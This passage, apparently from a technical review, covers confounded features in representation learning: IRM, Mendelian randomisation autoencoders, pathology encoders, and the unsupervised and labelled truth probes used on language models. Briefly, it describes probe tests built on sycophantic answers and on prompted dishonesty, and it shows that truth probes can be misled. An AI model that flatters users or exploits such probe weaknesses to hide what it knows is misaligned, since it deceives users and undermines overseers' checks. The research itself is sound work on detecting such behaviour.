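Suppose that Y = S + 0.8C in one group of hospitals and Y = S + 0.4C in a second group of the same size. Pooled least squares predicts S + 0.6C. IRM excludes any feature that contains C, because the best weight for that feature differs between the groups, and keeps S, whose best weight is 1 in both. If C then stops affecting Y, the mean squared error is 0.36 for the pooled model and zero for the IRM model.

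The exact condition is hard to optimise, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They multiply all predictions by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalise the encoder if changing w slightly would reduce the loss in any environment. The pooled model above would be penalised, because increasing w would reduce its loss in the first group of hospitals and decreasing w would reduce it in the second.

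Training for the worst environment, by contrast, can still produce a model that uses C. This is because, as Arjovsky and colleagues proved, its solution under standard conditions also solves a weighted version of ordinary training, at least to first order.

### When invariant risk minimisation fails

Two environments were enough in the example because there was only one confounder. Now let there be two, C₁ and C₂, independent and each with variance 1:

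First group: Y = S + 0.8C₁ + 0.4C₂

Second group: Y = S + 0.4C₁ + 0.8C₂

The sum C₁ + C₂ has a best weight of 0.6 in both groups, so it passes IRM's test. A model that uses both S and the sum has a training error of 0.08, compared with an average of 0.80 for S alone, so IRM keeps the sum. If neither confounder affects Y when the model is deployed, its error is 0.72. Adding a third group in which both coefficients are 0.4 would make the sum fail the test, because its best weight there is 0.4.

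Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that this holds generally for linear encoders in a classification model with normally distributed features. If there are more environments than dimensions along which the confounding features vary, IRM finds the rule that uses only the signal, except in degenerate cases. With the same number or fewer, some rule that uses the confounders satisfies the condition and has a lower loss than the correct rule, and it can do so even without using the signal. Hospitals can differ in stain, scanner, compression and patients, so a study with five hospitals may well have too few environments.

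Their result for nonlinear encoders is more worrying. They constructed an encoder that outputs only the signal for inputs close to the training environments, and both the signal and the confounders for all other inputs. Almost all training examples are close enough that the encoder outputs only the signal. With 100 confounding dimensions, one version differs from the correct rule on at most about four training examples in a million, so the IRM penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, however, it behaves like an ordinary model on nearly every input, and if the confounders' relation to the label has reversed there, it misclassifies almost all of them. The theorem shows that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them.

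IRM assumes that the environments vary enough for every combination of confounders to change its relation to the outcome. Refitting the predictor in each environment and comparing the weights is a useful check, but a combination such as C₁ + C₂ would pass it if its relation to the outcome were the same in all of them. A better check is to hold out the most unusual environment until the end and test the predictor on it.

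A method called ZIN tries to infer environments that nobody recorded. It assumes that the training environments are mixtures of a fixed number of linearly independent basic environments, according to *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025). Every version of IRM also needs outcomes, so it can select features from a trained latent representation but cannot guide an encoder that learns from unlabelled data.

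### A theorem for autoencoders

Mendelian randomisation uses inherited genetic variants, which parents pass on partly at random, to estimate how an exposure such as diabetes affects a disease. The estimate is biased if ancestry influences both the variants and the disease. In *Addressing Instrument-Outcome Confounding in Mendelian Randomization through Representation Learning*, Huang, Robinson and Locatello (2026) train an autoencoder on several environments, without using outcomes, to split the genetic data into a part W that is unrelated to confounders such as ancestry and a part V that depends on them. W corresponds to S here, and V to C.

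Their autoencoder must reconstruct the input perfectly, and a chosen set of latent entries must have the same distribution in every population. They prove that these entries then contain W and nothing of V, under four assumptions:

- The same invertible function combines W and V into the input in every population.
- W and V are independent within each population.
- W has the same distribution in every population.
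- V changes enough, and piece by piece. For each piece of V, there are two populations in which that piece changes in every direction, while the rest of V keeps its distribution and is independent of the piece.

If the combining function and the decoder are polynomials of the same degree, the chosen entries equal W up to a linear transformation and a constant. If too few entries are chosen, they contain only part of W.

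More flexible networks need a stronger fourth assumption. To see why, suppose C is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in one population and 1 in the other. An encoder could output S + (C − ½)² and C, and the decoder could recover S from these two entries. The first entry depends on C but has the same distribution in both populations, because C − ½ has mean −½ in one and ½ in the other, and squaring removes the difference in sign. When the input is (S, 3C), the polynomial theorem rules out this encoder by requiring a linear decoder. For general smooth functions, Huang and colleagues assume that no function that depends on a changing piece of V can have the same distribution in both populations. This assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, and a shift in the confounder's mean does not satisfy it.

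The method also looks for a different kind of stability than IRM does. The table shows both methods applied to the numerical example, with linear functions and one dimension of the autoencoder's latent reserved for the invariant part.

| What differs between environments | IRM keeps | Invariant entry keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of C on Y | S | No preference |
| The distribution of C | S and C | S |
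| The distribution of S | S and C | C |

In the last row, the autoencoder labels the confounder as the stable part. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that matching feature distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance for this reason. Medical images carry this risk. In Zech and colleagues' data, pneumonia was far more common in images from Mount Sinai than in those from the NIH, so the distribution of diseased lungs differed too. Sampling the same proportion of sick patients from each hospital would help, but that requires knowing their diagnoses.

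The assumptions fit genetics better, and Huang and colleagues also designed their main test to satisfy them. They took 652 variants from 8,000 people of East Asian ancestry and 8,000 of African ancestry and reduced them to ten components. They used the component that differed most between the groups as V and resampled the others so that their distributions matched across the groups. They then simulated exposures and outcomes. Standard estimates of the two causal effects were off by up to 0.3. Adjusting for the population label reduced this bias but did not remove it, while using the learned W brought it close to zero.

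In a separate simulation where W had two dimensions, setting aside four entries for it increased the bias, probably because the spare entries captured some information about V. The theorem allows spare entries, but it assumes perfect training. Developers can check whether the chosen entries keep their distribution in a new population, but they cannot tell from unlabelled inputs whether W itself is constant. Huang and colleagues say that tests for sufficient variation in V have yet to be developed.

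### Two images of the same tissue

Pairs of inputs provide more direct evidence. If the same slide goes through two scanners, the signal stays at S while the nuisance changes from C to C′. In the numerical example, the two inputs differ by (0, 3(C′ − C)), which identifies the second coordinate as the nuisance. This difference also shows which of the two accounts of the data is right, because explaining it with U and V would require both to change together. Artificial augmentations are meant to do the same, but they work only if they change the nuisance proportionally more than the signal.

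Pathologists have made such pairs. The PLISM collection shows sections from 46 organs under 13 staining conditions and seven scanners, and SCORPION contains 480 tissue samples, each imaged on five scanners. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) further trained ten encoders to ignore stain and scanner, and used both collections to analyse one of them, H-Optimus-0. They describe their method as lightweight and label-free but do not disclose the loss or the training data, so other researchers cannot tell whether it relied on pairs.

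The Robustness Index compares how strongly tissue and hospital determine an encoder's nearest neighbours. Its average over the ten encoders rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows results for six encoders before and after the additional training. The gene column gives the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity, and the last three columns are benchmark scores out of 100.

| Encoder | Robustness Index | Genes | Linear probe, patches | Segmentation | Whole-slide tasks |
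|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.757 to 0.908 | 0.414 to 0.429 | 86.3 to 85.5 | 68.1 to 67.6 | 55.6 to 57.3 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 to 0.924 | 0.395 to 0.417 | 84.4 to 84.6 | 66.0 to 67.6 | 54.6 to 58.0 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 to 0.918 | 0.420 to 0.418 | 85.1 to 85.3 | 67.2 to 66.8 | 54.0 to 55.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 to 0.885 | 0.388 to 0.410 | 82.4 to 83.0 | 61.1 to 65.8 | 54.5 to 56.7 |
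| H0-mini | 0.814 to 0.868 | 0.396 to 0.408 | 83.5 to 82.4 | 67.7 to 67.5 | 56.7 to 56.9 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 to 0.806 | 0.375 to 0.394 | 79.3 to 80.7 | 66.5 to 65.3 | 54.1 to 55.8 |

All ten encoders improved on the whole-slide tasks, and nine improved on gene activity. Linear probes on patches became less accurate for four encoders, and segmentation (outlining tissue regions) got worse for six, though the losses were small, mostly under one point. Filiot and colleagues conclude that there was no trade-off, which is true of most of the averages but not of every task. UNI2-h moved up the patch benchmark mainly because its confidence scores became better calibrated and it resisted adversarial attacks better.

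The gains carried over to hospitals that the additional training had not covered. On lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals, Phikon-v2's latents clustered by hospital before the training and not at all by whether the tissue contained cancer, but afterwards the reverse was true. The older Phikon improved much less on these slides, with a Robustness Index of 0.244 after training. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how well a downstream model performs at a new hospital.

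Filiot and colleagues also examined how deep in the encoder the change went. H-Optimus-0's score for finding the same piece of tissue in an image from another scanner rose from 0.91 to 0.99, and the middle layers improved as well. A scanner change seemed to shift the final latents by a nearly constant amount, which suggests that subtracting the shift might work. They doubt that this would be enough because the encoder became robust over many layers, but that is indirect evidence.

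Using pairs assumes that everything that changes between the two images is unwanted and that everything that stays the same may be kept. The first assumption holds almost perfectly for two scans of one slide, but less well for neighbouring sections with different stains, which contain slightly different tissue. The second assumption is weaker, because a confounder that is the same in both images cannot be detected from the pairs. For example, a patient's age and ancestry are the same in both scans of a slide, but both can differ between hospitals. Probing the finished latents for such characteristics would show whether they remain.

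### Estimating the hidden covariates

An encoder can try to collect the confounder in a separate part of the latent instead of keeping it out. Geneticists have long estimated hidden covariates this way with linear methods. In *USADAE*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a nonlinear version for RNA sequencing data, which record gene activity.

USADAE has two encoders, one for biology and one for confounders, and a single decoder that rebuilds the input from both latents. An adversary classifies whether a biology latent and a confounder latent came from the same sample. The encoders are trained to make it misclassify, which pushes the two latents towards independence. In earlier adversarial training, the adversary instead predicted a recorded confounder.

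Independence alone cannot determine which latent holds the biology or, by Locatello and colleagues' theorem, how to divide the factors. USADAE therefore includes a classifier that predicts a biological label from the first latent, such as whether a breast cancer has oestrogen receptors. Although the method's name includes "unsupervised", only the confounders are unlabelled. In practice, "biology" means whatever helps to predict the chosen label, and the rest of the variation can end up among the confounders.

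The breast cancer results show why this choice matters. Chen and colleagues count it as a success that the confounder latent predicts tumour grade better than two linear methods do. But grade was one of the two outcomes Dincer and colleagues wanted their latents to predict. A researcher who subtracted USADAE's confounders before studying grade would remove part of the signal.

In a simulation with 1,000 samples, the confounder latent captured the hidden covariates well. It predicted age with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.71 and 0.69 for the linear methods, and predicted the biological group no better than chance. But the biological latent still predicted age with an R² of 0.42. The two latents' R² values for age add up to 1.29. The sum could not exceed 1 if the latents were independent, so the adversary had not made them independent.

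USADAE's covariates are still useful for adjustment. Including them in the analysis of simulated data helped identify the genes whose activity really differed between the groups. The evidence from real tumours is weaker, because nobody knows which genes should differ. Chen and colleagues judged those results by whether the genes belonged to pathways linked to breast cancer, and used different cut-offs for different methods to obtain similar numbers of genes. A search for genes under local genetic control in pig muscle found 9,779 with USADAE and 9,838 with PEER, an established linear method, with 8,555 in common.

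The method assumes that the chosen label covers all the biology of interest and is independent of the confounders. Independence fails if one laboratory supplied most of the receptor-positive tumours, since a latent that predicts receptor status would then also predict the laboratory. Chen and colleagues tested the separation by withholding known covariates during training and predicting them afterwards, which is a sensible check for any such method. Users should also check whether the confounder latent predicts other biological traits before they subtract it.

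## Confounded features in language models

Language models learn features by predicting missing or upcoming words in large amounts of text. Each layer represents a passage as lists of numbers called activations, which are the passage's latent representation at that layer. Researchers train probes on these activations to find features such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement.

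Truth helps to predict text, so a model can learn to represent it. The model's output may still be false, as when it repeats a common misconception. A probe that detected truth in the activations could catch such errors, but it might instead detect something that only correlates with truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier work linked truthful answers to writing style, such as the formal tone of an encyclopedia. It reports that models also learn a truth feature that does not depend on vocabulary, but more slowly, as simplicity bias would suggest.

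### Contrast-consistent search

Labels are a problem here. Nobody knows the answers to some questions, and a probe trained on people's labels may learn what people believe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore developed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels:

1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
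2. Record the language model's activations for both.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for the "no" statements. This removes the constant difference between the words "Yes" and "No".
4. Train a linear probe whose output p, between 0 and 1, is meant to be the probability that a statement is true.

For each pair, the loss is

[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

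The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term, on the right, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would behave this way. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%.

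The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so even this evaluation used some information from labels.

### Why other features satisfy the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss without detecting truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, and let h be 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A probe that detects whether the number of letters is even therefore has the same loss as a perfect detector of truth.

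A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any set of yes-or-no answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss. To build it, replace p with 1 − p for both statements of every question on which the original probe gives a different answer. (This proof uses a version of the confidence term that treats 0 and 1 alike.)

Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to a theorem by Locatello and colleagues that unlabelled data cannot separate underlying factors. They point out that their own theorems show only that a probe for a given property exists. A linear probe may be unable to compute that property, and training may not find a probe that can.

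### Random words and Alice's opinion

The researchers therefore tested which features training finds. The main experiments used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews that were either positive or negative. Each prompt contained a review followed by its sentiment, and had two versions, one that gave the sentiment as "positive" and one that gave it as "negative". They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest.

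Unsupervised probes classified the original reviews well, but when "Banana" or "Shed" was added to each review, accuracy on sentiment was about 50%, no better than guessing. Simple methods based on principal components or clustering usually separated the reviews by the added word rather than by sentiment. CCS gave mixed results across 50 random starting points, but many of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

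In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a fictional expert called Alice. The probes predicted her opinion well and the actual sentiment poorly. In a subtler version, the prompt left out her opinion of the passage but described her as disliking capitalism and giving wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers for companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right ones.

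The effect depends on the model and the task. On a topic-classification task, the simple methods still found the topic despite the added words. A model further trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to mislead the probes. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that the probes may detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one Alice used, rather than her opinion.

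### Why a word shared by both statements can mislead the probe

The word "Banana" may not cancel when a probe compares the two statements of a pair, even though it appears in both. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that the language model may also store combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana", which differ between the two statements.

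We can adapt the numerical example to show this. Let S be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let C be 1 for Banana and −1 for Shed, independently of S. Let L be 1 for the statement "positive" and −1 for "negative". Suppose the activations are

(LS, 3LC, C)

The first entry records whether the statement is true, the second combines the label with the added word, and the third records the word alone. The two statements in a pair differ by (2S, 6C, 0). This difference has variance 4 in the first entry and 36 in the second, so the first principal component separates Banana from Shed.

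CCS also favors high-variance directions. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes with one term of the loss at a time. On film reviews, accuracy was 87% with both terms, 81% with the confidence term alone and 60% with the consistency term alone. The consistency term contributed less, even though it expresses the logic of truth. The confidence term rewards outputs near 0 or 1, which are easiest to produce along directions where the activations vary a lot.

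### Repairs and their limits

To fix this, Laurito and colleagues average the activations of the two statements in each pair and cluster the pairs by these averages. In the example, the average is (0, 0, C), which encodes the added word but contains no information about truth. They then subtract the mean activations separately within each cluster. Among the Banana prompts, 3LC is the same for every "positive" statement, so the subtraction removes it and leaves LS.

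They tested this on Mistral-7B, a smaller language model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the ordinary method first and the cluster method second.

| Test | CCS | First principal component | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 to 77 | 51 to 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 to 77 | 68 to 69 | 85 |
| Common misconceptions, plain prompt | 66 to 65 | 66 to 66 | 81 |
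| Common misconceptions, careful professor | 76 to 76 | 79 to 79 | 81 |

Clustering recovered much of the lost accuracy but did not help with the last problem, in which accuracy depends on whether the prompt attributes the answers to a careful professor. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the subtler Alice result on three models, and Alice's stated opinion misled fewer probes than in the original study.

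All these distractors were random. If every positive review had ended in Banana and every negative one in Shed, subtracting the cluster averages would have removed the sentiment too.

Schouten and Bloem replaced the loss with one that measures consistency relative to variance. The new loss has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on the starting point, and its accuracy was similar to that of CCS. In the example, however, LS and 3LC both reverse perfectly between the two statements, so this measure gives both the same score.

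In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, some using no labels and others using labels from a much easier task, such as comparing two numbers. On school mathematics problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points when a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions at random. Most lost less than five points with extra punctuation and less than two with a change of tense, which suggests that the damage depends on how prominent the distractor is to the model.

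The researchers also used political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's answers still matched the political-leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. The exceptions combined many principal components by a vote, but this did not solve the problem reliably. A partial test of cluster normalisation did not change their conclusions.

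More elaborate consistency rules have a similar weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. In one test, the method had to choose the better of two poems, where "better" secretly meant mentioning the sun. It did no better than guessing because nothing in the model connected a poem's quality to the sun.

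### Sentence patterns linked to a subject

Shortcuts also affect language models' answers. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studied links between a question's subject area and its sequence of parts of speech. The subject area is a confounder because it influences both how people phrase a question and what the answer is.

One test changes a question's wording and grammatical pattern separately. For "Where is Paris located?", the variants are a version with synonyms, one with a contradictory word ("Where is Paris undefined?"), one with random words in the same pattern ("Quickly sit Paris clouded?") and a paraphrase with a new pattern. A model that still answers "France" to the nonsensical versions may be responding to the pattern instead of the meaning.

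To control the correlation, the researchers built 21,606 training examples from Wikipedia facts and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. The sentences stated only that two things were related, so nothing in their meaning favoured one type of fact. They then continued training three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, and tested each fact in its usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject. The table shows how often the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, answered correctly.

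| Wording | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Changing the pattern more than halved accuracy, while replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference. But the model rarely answered correctly when the words were random, even with the pattern intact, so it seems to have relied on both the pattern and familiar kinds of words. The smaller models also lost accuracy in another subject's pattern, so the larger size did not prevent the problem.

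The evidence from models without this special training is weaker. In classifying the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy with synonyms fell from 0.85 in patterns that Shaib and colleagues counted as familiar to 0.48 in others, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. Some patterns may simply be harder, which would produce a gap even if the model had learned no link between pattern and subject. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm what data the model was trained on. They did not test reasoning models.

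### Probes trained with labels

Labels prevent a probe from settling on an arbitrary prominent feature, but the probe can still fail on new kinds of statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts had a nearly perfect AUC from the fourth layer of a language model onwards. When tested on negated versions of those facts, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. One explanation is that they detected whether the things mentioned belong together. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false but mentions a matching city and country. Probes on the middle layers handled negation well.

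Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained separate probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind and worked well on the other four. The probes did little better than guessing, with AUCs of about 0.55, on two other tests. One contained answers that a model had changed to agree with the user. In the other, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies because those statements broke the instruction.

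A single probe trained on all the datasets performed well on every one. As in last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, the activations already contained the necessary information, and the narrower training data had produced the wrong weights. But the combined probe cannot be measuring factual truth alone, because a probe that did would give the opposite of the correct answers on the pretend-dishonesty test.

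Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) from its similarity to a probe trained on the new data:

similarity = wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b)

Here wₐ and w_b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the new data. This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores, so it is not surprising that it predicts transfer. Computing it requires labels for the new data, so a user without labels cannot use it to anticipate poor transfer. Comparing the weights without Σ predicted transfer much less well (R² = 0.56), because the data hardly vary along many of the directions in which the weights differ.

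### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a language model's activations from a latent vector with many thousands of entries, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each entry will represent one recognisable concept, so that users can remove the entries they distrust.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder latents with ordinary logistic regression on the activations, using 113 classification datasets. Eight of the datasets also had test data that differed from the training data, for example in language. The sparse autoencoder probes were often less robust to these changes than logistic regression.

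One entry detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The entry represented a narrower concept than its label suggested, but it was not a shortcut in the usual sense, since it detected living rooms.

Another experiment used a separate language model to rank eight entries by relevance and kept only the best. This raised the AUC on changed data by 0.024 for living rooms and by 0.052 for a test of whether a sentence answers a question. Both gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the change in data, so irrelevant entries were not the main cause of failure.

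Readable entries in a sparse autoencoder helped expose a flawed dataset. An entry that responded mainly to full stops could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same shortcut without a sparse autoencoder, by checking which words and punctuation marks in other text an ordinary probe scored highest.

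### How language models differ from image and gene encoders

Unsupervised probes favour high-variance features, as autoencoders do, but at a different stage. A short autoencoder latent can lose the signal altogether. In the random-word test, the signal was still in the activations, and a labelled probe could read the sentiment from them with 94% accuracy, but the unsupervised probes were close to guessing. The random words were unrelated to sentiment, which makes them noise rather than a confounder, but they could still mislead CCS because it has no labels to show which feature matters.

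A character's opinion also differs from a scanner's trace because it is useful for the language model's own task, since predicting what Alice will write next requires some record of what she thinks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect models to store the beliefs of many people and political groups. Those beliefs can be as logically consistent as the truth, so stricter consistency rules may not exclude them. Burns had suggested that such features would be few enough to check one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt this.

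The wanted signal is also harder to define in language models. A pathologist can label a tumour, but researchers have no agreed procedure for establishing what knowledge a language model contains, as opposed to what people think it contains.

Text has a practical advantage because researchers can easily rewrite it. They can show a model the same review with Banana and with Shed, whereas comparing scanners requires scanning the same slide twice. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends testing probes on cases where the possible targets disagree, such as a true statement that a character denies. It warns that a probe can pass validation on familiar data and still measure the wrong thing, even when a linear model could recover the truth from the same activations. These tests can rule out only the alternatives that researchers think to include.
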